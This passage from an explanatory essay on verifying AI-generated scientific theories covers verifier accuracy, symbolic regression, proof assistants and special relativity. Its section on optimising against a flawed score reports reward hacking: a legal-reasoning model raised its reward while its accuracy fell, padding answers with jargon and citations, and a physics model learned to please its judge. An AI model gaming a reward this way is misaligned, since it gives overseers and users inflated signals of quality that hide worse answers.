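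These models are old, and stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar reanalysed the same data and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A verifier's error rate measured on one generator may therefore not hold for another. This is compatible with the earlier result, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. For illustration, a model that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 97% even if f is 31%, while one that is right 10% of the time reaches only 88% with f at 1.5%.

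### Stricter thresholds

Many verifiers give a score, and the user chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. The graph of t against f across all thresholds is the verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It starts at the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends where the verifier accepts everything.

A stricter threshold helps if f falls faster than t. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how far this can go. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, then precision approaches

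mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as the threshold rises and the number of samples grows without limit. Taking the highest-scoring of N candidates leads to the same limit. With one right candidate in 10,000, a precision of 50% requires a slope of about 10,000, so among the very highest scores the verifier must favour right candidates over wrong ones by that factor. The exception is a verifier with some threshold that only right candidates can reach. That verifier can achieve perfect precision.

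A small search provides almost no information about this slope, because with few samples the threshold has to be lenient and performance depends on the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, two verifiers can perform identically up to any given budget and then diverge, one towards 0% accuracy and the other towards 100%. They saw a milder divergence when two Qwen3 models of different sizes checked a smaller model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The two verifiers did equally well with few samples, but a clear gap opened as the number grew.

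Youden's index, t − f, is a common summary of a verifier's quality, but it can also mislead. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts at random, and the verifier in the worked example scores 0.94. However, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula in which the benefit of resampling depends on this index multiplied by p and divided by the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. In the example, this reduces the 0.94 to about 0.01.

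### Whether to spend computing on answers or on checks

Checking candidates with a language model uses computing that could have generated more candidates. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods given equal computing. One, voting, sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. The other sampled fewer solutions and had a model check each one up to 32 times. On 128 competition mathematics problems, checking needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Earlier comparisons had made checking look efficient because they counted only the solutions and left out the computing used to check them.

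Zeng and colleagues' web-search agents gained more from checking than from extra attempts, probably because each check took much less computing than an attempt. Singhi and colleagues allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution. For larger computing budgets, they recommend increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

Iyengar tested that rule and several others, such as always using the strongest model, and each lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. A plan based on a small trial came within 0.8 points of the best possible split in every setting. The trial has to use problems with known answers so that the user can measure t and f. In a search for new physical theories, the only such problems are discoveries that people have already made.

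### Research-level physics problems

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried parallel search on TPBench, a collection of theoretical physics problems with known answers. For each problem a model wrote 50 candidate solutions, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one. Their own method removed duplicates and then went through each remaining derivation step by step. Wherever a step involved algebra or calculus, an AI agent wrote a short program in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and compared the result with the step. It repeated the whole check ten times and picked the solution with the best average. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two hardest levels:

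| Selection method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, averaged over 50 | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model grades its own solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy check | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the research-level problems of level 5, self-grading did no better than a single attempt, and voting helped a little. Seven of the 11 problems had at least one correct candidate, and the SymPy check solved six of them. The evidence is encouraging but thin, since one problem changes the score by nine percentage points and voting solved one more problem than the SymPy check at level 4. With another model, o4-mini-high, the check solved four level 5 problems and voting solved three.

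The check worked because a computer can verify algebra. It could not handle the general tensor calculus used in general relativity or the path integrals used in quantum theory. It also tested only whether each step followed from the one before. In a TPBench problem the physics is given, so a sound derivation normally leads to the right answer, but the same check would also pass a sound derivation from false postulates.

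### Optimising against a flawed score

Extra samples can also do harm when a search picks the candidate with the highest score and a flaw in the scoring gives some candidates higher scores than they deserve.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a generator that has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary and appear 49% of the time each. The third appears 2% of the time and gets the highest score, mainly because of a feature unrelated to quality. The score looks sound on typical outputs because the better of the two ordinary ones scores higher. A user who draws one sample gets the bad output 2% of the time. A user who draws 100 and keeps the top scorer gets it whenever it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a rare correct answer by the same formula,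 so parallel search is just as good at finding rare flaws in the score.

Errors in a score do damage when they favour particular candidates, and the damage depends on how large the rare errors are. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score changes nothing, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, because the ranking stays the same. But if huge errors are more common than outstanding candidates, the top scores belong mostly to candidates with huge errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as extreme errors become more common, harder selection first stops helping and then makes the results worse. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues showed that picking the top scorer gets worse with more samples only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that some higher-scoring candidates are right less often than lower-scoring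 ones.

Training against a score has the same effect as sampling. Dorner and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward, carried to its limit, produces the same answers as resampling until the verifier accepts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed model in place of human judgement and optimised against an imperfect imitation of that model. The score given by the fixed model rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

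*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked this in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. When researchers trained a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1900 to rediscover later physics, it likewise learned to produce answers that its judge scored highly.

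## Choosing a theory to fit data already collected

A computer can compare a theory's output with observations already collected using little computation. One part of theory-making, finding a theory that fits those observations, is therefore an NP search problem in which the theory itself is the certificate.

### A theory as a short program

Write the observations as one long string of symbols, and think of a theory as a program that prints the string. If the program is much shorter than the string, the data must contain some regularity that it exploits. The search then comes down to one question:

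Is there a program of at most s symbols that outputs this data set within t steps?

The certificate for a "yes" is the program. To check it, a computer counts its symbols, runs it for t steps and compares the output with the data. Without the time limit, the check could run forever on a program that never stops. The question also has to state t in unary, as a row of t marks. In decimal notation, each extra digit would make the check ten times longer, so its running time would grow exponentially with the length of the question. The certificate stays short because a program longer than the data has no advantage over one that just contains the data.

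If P equaled NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could find the shortest such program. It would halve the range of possible values of s each round, so a data set of a million symbols would take about 20 rounds. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson imagined using such an algorithm to find the smallest circuits (networks of simple logic gates) that output a table of past stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. He thought people might study the circuits to make a fortune on Wall Street, retrace evolution or generate a 38th Shakespeare play. He relied on a broad principle, which he did not prove, that "that which we can compress we can understand", and that people can predict what they understand.

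The certificate shows only that a theory fits the data. Proving that it is the simplest such theory would require a "no" answer for every smaller s, and a "no" has no known short certificate here, as with satisfiability.

Aaronson returned to the idea in a blog post, *The NP genie*, which imagines a genie that can answer questions only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check without trusting the genie. He meant "NP" in a human sense, not the technical one. His first question was which physics beyond current theories people could confirm with the technology of 2018, and with what experiments. Physicists would have to run those experiments to check even a perfect answer, whereas checking a program that prints old data takes only a computer. A commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, added that people are fallible verifiers, and that the plans that sound good to them are not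 always the ones that work.

### What an exact match leaves out

Real measurements contain errors, and a program that printed the measurements exactly would have to print the errors too. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance for how far the program's output may differ from the measurements.

The third law of planetary motion, which the astronomer Johannes Kepler published in 1619, shows why the choice of tolerance matters. The law is T² = a³, where T is the time a planet takes to circle the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's. For Jupiter, a is about 5.2, and the law gives a period roughly two days longer than the true one, which is just under 12 years. The law passes with a tolerance of 0.1% but fails with 0.01%. The gap comes from Jupiter's mass, not from measurement error. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which in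 Newton's theory shortens its period slightly. Someone with only the table of distances and periods could not tell whether to ignore the gap or explain it.

One standard remedy is to choose the theory that minimizes the length of the program plus the length of the corrections that turn its output into the data. Halving the typical error saves about one binary digit per measurement, so a refinement that adds 500 binary digits to the program is worthwhile if it halves the errors of more than 500 measurements. This method measures accuracy and simplicity in the same unit, but it makes the choice depend on how many measurements people happen to have made.

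A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In the essay that quotes Gödel's letter, Aaronson discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the rival hypothesis that they are green until 2030 and blue afterwards. The rival looks needlessly complicated in English. But in a language that had the word "grue" for "green until 2030 and blue afterwards", and no word for "green", the rival would be shorter. Aaronson replies that a speaker of that language could define the missing words once, which adds a fixed number of symbols however large the problem is, so the effect fades as problems grow. That helps less with physics, where the competing laws may be very short. If two laws differ in length by ten symbols, adding 50 symbols of definitions to one of them can reverse which is shorter.

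Aaronson notes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express at all. Someone who had never learned about differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only through an enormous table of solved cases. The theory would look as clumsy to them as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, with its circles upon circles.

Finally, somebody has to decide which data call for a law. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao points out that Kepler's third law rested on six data points, one for each known planet. The later astronomer Johann Bode took the same six distances and fitted a different rule to them. In its usual form, the distances are 0.4 and then 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It left a gap between Mars and Jupiter where no one had seen a planet. Astronomers then found three new bodies:

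| Body | Distance by Bode's rule | True distance | Period by Kepler's law (years) | True period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus (1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Ceres (1801) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Neptune (1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 | 164.9 | 164.8 |

Kepler's third law and Bode's law were both short, both fitted the six planets then known, and both later made two good predictions. But Neptune did not fit Bode's law. Tao calls Bode's law a numerical fluke and says that Kepler was quite lucky that six points led him to the right conclusion. As a young man, Kepler had made the same kind of mistake as Bode when he tried to derive the planets' distances by nesting the five regular solids between their spheres. The real distances differed by about 10%. Astronomers now think that the distances depend mostly on how the solar system happened to form, while the link between distance and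 period follows from gravity.

### When a good fit predicts new cases

Under certain conditions, a theory that fits enough old data will probably fit new data. This result comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, and Aaronson's essay gives a short proof.

Suppose a learner considers a finite set of hypotheses, |H| in number, and tests them on m examples drawn independently at random. Choose a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable risk δ. If

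m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples is also right on at least a share 1 − ε of new cases from the same source.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε passes one random test with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m tests with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them passes all m tests is less than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

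A short hypothesis can be trusted on fewer examples because there are few short hypotheses. Fewer than 2ˢ⁺¹ programs have at most s binary digits. For programs of up to 100 digits, about 7,700 examples are enough to keep the risk of an error rate above 1% to one in a thousand. For programs of up to 1,000 digits, about 70,000 are enough.

This helps parallel search, because each new example makes a wrong hypothesis less likely to fit all the data. At a tolerated error rate of 1%, a generator that proposes a million times as many theories needs only about 1,400 more examples. Six examples are too few for the guarantee to be useful, since a rule that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of getting all six right.

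Aaronson points out that the simple formula covers only a finite number of hypotheses, whereas physical laws often contain constants that can take any value. Mathematicians have largely solved this by replacing |H|, the number of hypotheses, with a measure of how flexible the hypotheses are. He also notes that the theorem gives no method for finding a hypothesis that fits. If modern cryptography is secure, some short rules produce data that look so random that no efficient program could work out the rule.

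The remaining drawback, which Aaronson considers the most serious, is that the new cases have to come from the same distribution as the old ones. He writes that the theorem applies to a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not to Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any that people had observed.

A short rule can fit all the data collected and still fail on other kinds of cases, as special relativity shows. Suppose a learner in 1905 had taken its examples from ordinary clocks on trains and ships. The rule "moving clocks keep normal time" would have fitted every example within measurement error, because even a clock moving at 30 kilometres a second, the speed at which the Earth circles the Sun, loses only about a sixth of a second a year. The rule is also shorter than Einstein's formula. The theorem's guarantee would have held too, because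 the rule works for nearly every other clock on a train or ship. But the rule fails badly for particles moving at close to the speed of light, which were not in the sample.

Data can also be too scarce for the theorem to apply. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that data compression can't explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because he had so few observations to compress. Zahavy concludes that large language models are structurally incapable of the leap to new axioms. The history supports the point about compression, but one example of human discovery can't establish what a machine is unable to do.

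### Programs that search for equations

*Symbolic regression* is the practical version of the search for a short program. The user supplies a table of measurements and a list of ingredients, such as addition, multiplication and sines. The software builds formulas from the ingredients, adjusts their constants, measures how well each formula fits the data, and looks for one that is accurate and short. PySR, a widely used program, evolves several populations of formulas in parallel. AI Feynman instead looks for features that equations in physics often have, such as symmetries and matching units, and uses them to break the problem into smaller ones.

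These programs can be impressive with perfect data. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a collection from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, using 100,000 exact data points for each. But in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues describe a harder test that used 81 of those equations, with ten slightly noisy data points for each. AI Feynman recovered 40 of them, and the equation-finder in a newer system, AI-Descartes, recovered 49.

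AI-Descartes, introduced in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023), checks formulas against background theory as well as data. It first generates formulas from the data alone. A theorem prover then tries to derive each one from background axioms the user supplies. If no derivation exists, the system measures how far the formula is from what the axioms imply. It can't use that result to repair the formula, because it doesn't use the axioms when generating formulas.

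AI-Hilbert, the system that Cory-Wright and colleagues built, searches for a formula that minimises a weighted sum of two distances, one to the data and the other to the nearest formula that follows from the axioms. Good axioms can therefore make up for sparse data, and good data for incomplete axioms. However, every axiom and law has to be a polynomial equation or inequality, which excludes sines, exponentials and derivatives in their usual form.

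Kepler's third law can serve as an example. Take two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at distances d₁ and d₂ from the point around which they both turn. Let F be the gravitational force between them, G the gravitational constant and w the rate at which they turn. Newton's theory supplies three axioms:

m₁d₁ = m₂d₂

F(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂

F = m₂d₂w²

Eliminating F and then using the first axiom gives

w²(d₁ + d₂)³ = G(m₁ + m₂)

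The period is inversely proportional to w, so this is Kepler's law with the planet's own mass included on the right-hand side, which accounts for the two-day discrepancy in Jupiter's period. Along with a law like this, AI-Hilbert produces a recipe for deriving it from the axioms, and a computer can check the recipe by multiplying everything out. The recipe serves as a certificate for the law, but it assumes that the axioms are true.

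Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAT*, tested three of these systems on invented physics. Their software writes random sets of axioms whose units match, discards any set that leads to a contradiction, and derives a consequence from the rest. It then generates 1,000 data points that obey the consequence and adds noise if required. The systems had to recover the consequence. No system could have memorised the answers, since the laws were made up. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 22:

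| System | No noise | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| PySR | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| AI-Hilbert | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| AI-Hilbert with one false axiom | 10 | 7 | 5 |

AI Feynman and PySR received only the data, while AI-Hilbert also received the axioms. The axioms clearly helped, since AI-Hilbert lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced one of them with a false one. It still did slightly better than PySR, but with only 22 problems, that difference could easily be luck. The test also suited AI-Hilbert, because every law in it was a polynomial, and one of the researchers had helped to build the system. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that their way of generating equations may put AI Feynman at a disadvantage.

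Their software can also generate a harder task: finding the false axiom and proposing a better one. According to Srivastava and colleagues, no system of the time could do this. AI-Hilbert can do part of it. When the axioms contradict one another, it can select the subset that best explains the data, and Cory-Wright and colleagues report that it derived Einstein's formula for time dilation from axioms and data. But someone has to supply the correct axiom first, as Einstein did in 1905.

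Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences also have no common set of axioms to start from, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. They describe the new bottleneck as distinguishing formulas that merely fit the data from those that are scientifically meaningful.

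### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A neural network can fit data extremely well without producing a formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has also learned Newton's law of gravity.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's equations and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

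Next they trained the same network further on examples of the gravitational force between a planet and its star, and had it predict the force in other cases. If the network had already represented the motion in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance. The predictions were poor. The researchers took five samples of the predictions, used PySR to find the formula that best described each sample, and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three did not involve distance.

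When the researchers gave a very simple prediction method the true masses and positions and ran PySR on its predictions, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so PySR was not the cause of the earlier failure. They also tested three language models from 2025, giving each a planet's positions and the force at ten of 450 moments, without telling them that the numbers were forces. The models' predictions were mostly poor as well, though the test was small and newer models have long since surpassed these three.

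The learning theorem helps to explain how the network passed the test of fit without learning a law. The new solar systems came from the same simulator as the ones it was trained on. Its accuracy disappeared when it was asked about forces, a question that did not resemble its training.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues thought that the network's design was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without telling the network which bins were neighbours. The network learned the layout of space only roughly, so it could hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues gave their own network ordinary coordinates, and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

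They then varied how many past positions the network received and looked for physical quantities in its internal activity. With 100 positions, they could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (a score of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could recover the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough to calculate the planet's location and speed but too few to trace an ellipse, so the network has to calculate how far gravity will bend the path.

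This weakens the claim that such networks can't represent Newtonian forces, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that a quantity can be readable inside a network that doesn't use it, so they tested how the network behaved on a new task. Liu and colleagues also knew Newton's law beforehand, so they knew to try two positions and to look for a force.

Their network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that saw two, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, while calculating the force from two points does not. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that used Kepler's ellipses over the one that used Newton's forces. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), Mullainathan thinks people should judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of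 their theories as well as by their accuracy.

### When the better theory fits worse

Astronomers faced the same choice in the sixteenth century. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a theory in which the planets circle the Sun. By then, astronomers had been adjusting Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, for more than a thousand years. In Patel's interview, Tao says Copernicus's theory was a lot simpler than Ptolemy's but much less accurate until Kepler improved it.

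Tao's version slightly oversimplifies the history. Copernicus also needed small circles riding on larger ones, and his predictions were about as inaccurate as Ptolemy's. But ranking the two theories by fit, as a computer might, would still have given no good reason to choose the one that led to Kepler and Newton. Comparing the theories' lengths might not have helped either, because the extra circles made Copernicus's theory longer.

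Some of the evidence seemed to count against the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Patel mentions that Aristarchus had proposed it in the third century BC, and that people objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moved. The only possible reply was that the stars were too far away for anyone to notice the shift. That was correct, but astronomers did not measure the shift until 1838. Supporters also had to explain why people on a moving Earth don't fall over. As Tao says, this meant giving up the assumption that objects naturally come to rest, and fitting planetary positions would not have exposed that assumption.

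Patel compares Kepler to a language model set to produce very random output, because Kepler spent 20 years trying one relationship after another, including musical harmonies. Tao replies that the guesses were useful only because of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before them. Kepler's best attempt at a circular orbit for Mars missed some of Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He could have dismissed an error that small as noise in the older observations, but Brahe's were too precise for that, so he went on to the ellipse.

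Tao doubts that anyone can train an AI to recognise a fruitful theory the way they train it on smaller problems, because a theory's worth depends partly on what other people later do with it. A trainer in 1543 would have needed the elliptical orbits that Kepler published in 1609 to reward Copernicus's theory for its accuracy.

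## What internal consistency checks can and cannot settle

Theorists can also test a candidate theory without data, by checking that it doesn't contradict itself or accepted theories. These *internal consistency* checks take little work, and computers can run many of them. They rule out many bad candidates, but rival theories can pass them all.

### Checks that need no experiment

Suppose an AI proposes six formulas for the rate of a moving clock, which is the number of seconds the clock advances for each second on the ground. The clock's speed is v, and the speed of light is c.

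| Candidate | Units | Clock at rest | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(1 − v²/c) | fails | passes | passes |
| √(2 − v²/c²) | passes | fails | passes |
| 1 − v/c | passes | passes | fails |
| 1 − v²/c² | passes | passes | passes |
| √(1 − v²/c²) | passes | passes | passes |
| 1 | passes | passes | passes |

The first formula fails the units check because it subtracts v²/c, which is a speed, from the pure number 1. Its result would therefore change if someone switched from metres to miles. This check finds missing or extra quantities but not wrong numbers, so √(1 − 5v²/c²) would pass.

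The second check uses a limiting case, a situation where the theorist already knows the answer. A clock at rest on the ground must run at the same rate as the other clocks there, so the rate at v = 0 must be 1. The second formula gives √2, so it fails. This check can't reveal mistakes that appear only at other speeds.

The third check uses a symmetry. If space is the same in every direction, a clock moving left runs at the same rate as one moving right. At 60% of the speed of light, the third formula gives 0.4 in one direction and 1.6 in the other.

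Conservation laws test a theory on whole processes, such as a collision. Suppose two lumps of clay, each of mass m, fly at each other at 60% of the speed of light, c, then stick together and stop. Newton's momentum, mass times velocity, adds up to zero before and after. A second observer travels alongside one of the lumps and keeps going at the same velocity after the collision. By Einstein's rule for combining speeds, this observer sees the other lump approach at 88% of c and the joined lump move at 60% of c. Newton's momentum is then 0.88mc before the collision and 1.2mc after it. It is conserved for the first observer but not for the second, which contradicts the principle that the laws of physics are the same for both.

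Physicists resolved the contradiction by dividing Newton's momentum by √(1 − v²/c²). The total before the collision is then 1.875mc, and the total afterwards matches it only if the joined lump has a mass of 2.5m, not 2m. The extra mass comes from the energy of motion, which has turned into heat. The consistency check led to a new prediction, that an object has more mass when it is hot than when it is cold. But the contradiction alone didn't show which assumption was wrong, because a theorist could have kept Newton's momentum and rejected Einstein's rule for speeds.

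The same problem arises when a candidate contradicts an accepted theory. At everyday speeds, special relativity and Newton's mechanics agree too closely for anyone in 1905 to have told them apart. They disagree at high speeds, so a program that rejected every theory that conflicted with accepted physics would have rejected special relativity. Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Einstein kept that limit and spent years replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

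### Deriving the transformation without light

Three formulas in the table have not been ruled out. The light-clock argument picks out √(1 − v²/c²), but it assumes that light has the same speed for everyone. Since 1910, when Vladimir Ignatowski published the first derivation that omits this assumption, physicists have known how much can be derived without it.

An observer on the ground gives every event a position x and a time t. An observer on a train, moving at speed v in the x direction, gives the same event a position x′ and a time t′. Both observers measure time from the moment they pass each other. The task is to find x′ and t′ from x and t.

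1. **Space and time are uniform.** A ruler or a clock behaves the same way here and elsewhere, now and later. Equal distances and times on the ground must therefore correspond to equal distances and times on the train, so the formulas can contain only multiples of x and t, with no squares or other powers. The train observer sits at x′ = 0, which on the ground is x = vt, so x′ = A(x − vt). The time has the form t′ = Bt − Dx. The numbers A, B and D may depend on v.

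2. **Neither observer nor direction is special.** Seen from the train, the ground moves backwards at speed v. By the formulas in step 1, the point x = 0 moves at −Av/B, so A = B. Writing F for D/A gives t′ = A(t − Fx). To go back from the train to the ground, one uses the same formulas with v and F reversed in sign, so x = A(x′ + vt′). Substituting for x′ and t′ gives x = A²(1 − vF)x, and therefore A = 1/√(1 − vF).

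3. **A third observer gets the same kind of formula.** Suppose a third observer moves along the train at speed u relative to it. Going from the ground to the train and then to this observer gives

   x″ = AᵤAᵥ[(1 + uFᵥ)x − (u + v)t]

   t″ = AᵤAᵥ[(1 + vFᵤ)t − (Fᵤ + Fᵥ)x]

   where the subscripts show which speed each number belongs to. By step 2, the multiplier of x in the first line must equal the multiplier of t in the second. So uFᵥ = vFᵤ, or Fᵥ/v = Fᵤ/u. This holds for any two speeds, so F/v is the same number at every speed. Call it κ (kappa).

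The result is

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − κv²)

t′ = (t − κvx)/√(1 − κv²)

A clock on the train stays at x = vt, so its rate is √(1 − κv²). No single value of κ turns this into 1 − v²/c², so that formula is ruled out. The last two formulas in the table remain. If κ = 0, then x′ = x − vt and t′ = t, as in Newton's physics, where everyone shares the same time. If κ = 1/c², the equations are Einstein's. The two theories differ only in whether κ is zero or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ s²/m².

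Both theories are consistent. Each theory's formulas turn one pair of ordinary numbers into another and can be reversed, and applying them twice gives formulas of the same kind. If either set of formulas led to a contradiction, the algebra of ordinary numbers would contain one too.

The same is true of every other positive κ. Each can be written as 1/V², where V is a speed that all observers agree on, and V could just as well be a million kilometres a second. If κ is negative, written as −1/V², two forward speeds of 2V combine to a backward speed of 4V/3, and clocks on the ground run backwards for the third observer. A theorist can reject negative values by assuming that ordinary clocks never run backwards for anyone, but every value from zero upwards remains possible.

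An AI could therefore propose a million positive values of κ, and a perfect consistency check would accept them all. For these candidates, the chance t of accepting a right one and the chance f of accepting a wrong one are both 1, so passing the check does not change the odds between them.

### What Maxwell's equations add

James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, from the 1860s, contain two constants that people can measure with ordinary laboratory equipment. Together they give the speed of light, c. If the equations hold in the same form for every observer, a flash of light that follows x = ct on the ground must follow x′ = ct′ on the train. By the formulas above, its speed on the train is

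x′/t′ = (c − v)/(1 − κcv)

This equals c only if κ = 1/c².

If κ = 0, the speed on the train is c − v, and Maxwell's equations can be exactly right only for observers at rest in some medium that carries light. Most physicists in 1905 believed in such a medium, which involved no contradiction. One could also keep κ = 0 and the relativity principle but change Maxwell's equations, as the Swiss physicist Walter Ritz tried to do in 1908. Logic shows that the relativity principle, a shared time and Maxwell's equations can't all be exactly right, but not which of them to give up.

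Einstein gave up the assumption that time is the same for all observers. He began his paper with a physical reason to trust Maxwell's equations in every frame. Experiments had shown that moving a magnet towards a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil towards the magnet, so even his trust in the equations depended on data.

### Proof assistants in physics

A proof assistant can check all the algebra in the derivation. Logicians have written special relativity as a short list of axioms and used a proof assistant called Isabelle to check a proof that no observer moving at constant velocity can outrun light. One of the axioms is that all such observers measure the same speed of light. If someone replaced it with the axiom that all observers share the same time, Isabelle would check the theorems of Newton's physics just as easily.

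Until recently, few physicists would have had time to write formal proofs. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of formal code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

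AI models are also finding errors in physics without formal proofs. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the official solutions to the rest, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now gives Astra one of his old papers a day and says it comments on nearly every one. The 50 problems all had definite answers within accepted theories.

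In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) propose a way to use proof assistants in sciences other than mathematics. An AI agent turns a question into a mathematical model, lists every assumption, and then derives an answer in Lean. Once Lean accepts the proof, a human scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and approves them or sends them back.

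One of the four test questions was about a box of 50 balls. Ten draws have all been black, and in similar boxes the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. How likely is the next ball to be black? An ordinary solution can leave out the assumption that drawn balls stay out of the box, and the exact distribution of black balls among boxes, which the average and standard deviation don't determine. The agent can't complete the proof in Lean until it writes both down.

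Two agents worked on each question separately, and all eight answers were correct. The table shows how many lines the human had to check, out of all the lines in the proof.

| Question | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the next ball | 23 of 363 | 24 of 289 |
| Number of fish in a lake | 97 of 428 | 39 of 207 |
| When to salt water so that it boils sooner | 41 of 329 | 27 of 273 |
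| When a cup of coffee cools to 60 °C | 25 of 115 | 16 of 273 |

The human read about 13% of the lines overall, though in seven of the eight runs they had to review the work more than once. These were small problems in familiar science, where an expert can judge whether an assumption is reasonable. For special relativity, the human would have had to approve Einstein's two postulates, which experts disagreed about in 1905.

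Medvedev and colleagues explain why Lean cannot prove a scientific theory from data alone, however much data there is. Lean checks whether conclusions follow from assumptions. Scientists usually reason in the other direction, from observations to a theory that would predict them, and the observations never logically imply the theory. Turning that step into a proof requires another assumption, such as a probability model, which a human then has to judge.

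A checked proof also can't show that a line of research is worth pursuing. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post from October 2026, discusses a 123-page paper by the physicist Nathaniel Craig on describing the weak nuclear force on a grid of points. GPT-6 Astra led the work on the proof and carried out checks in Lean. The post describes the result as a modest advance in an approach that researchers had largely abandoned as unpromising, and expresses doubt that it will lead to anything interesting.

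### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. That second check can go wrong in surprising ways.

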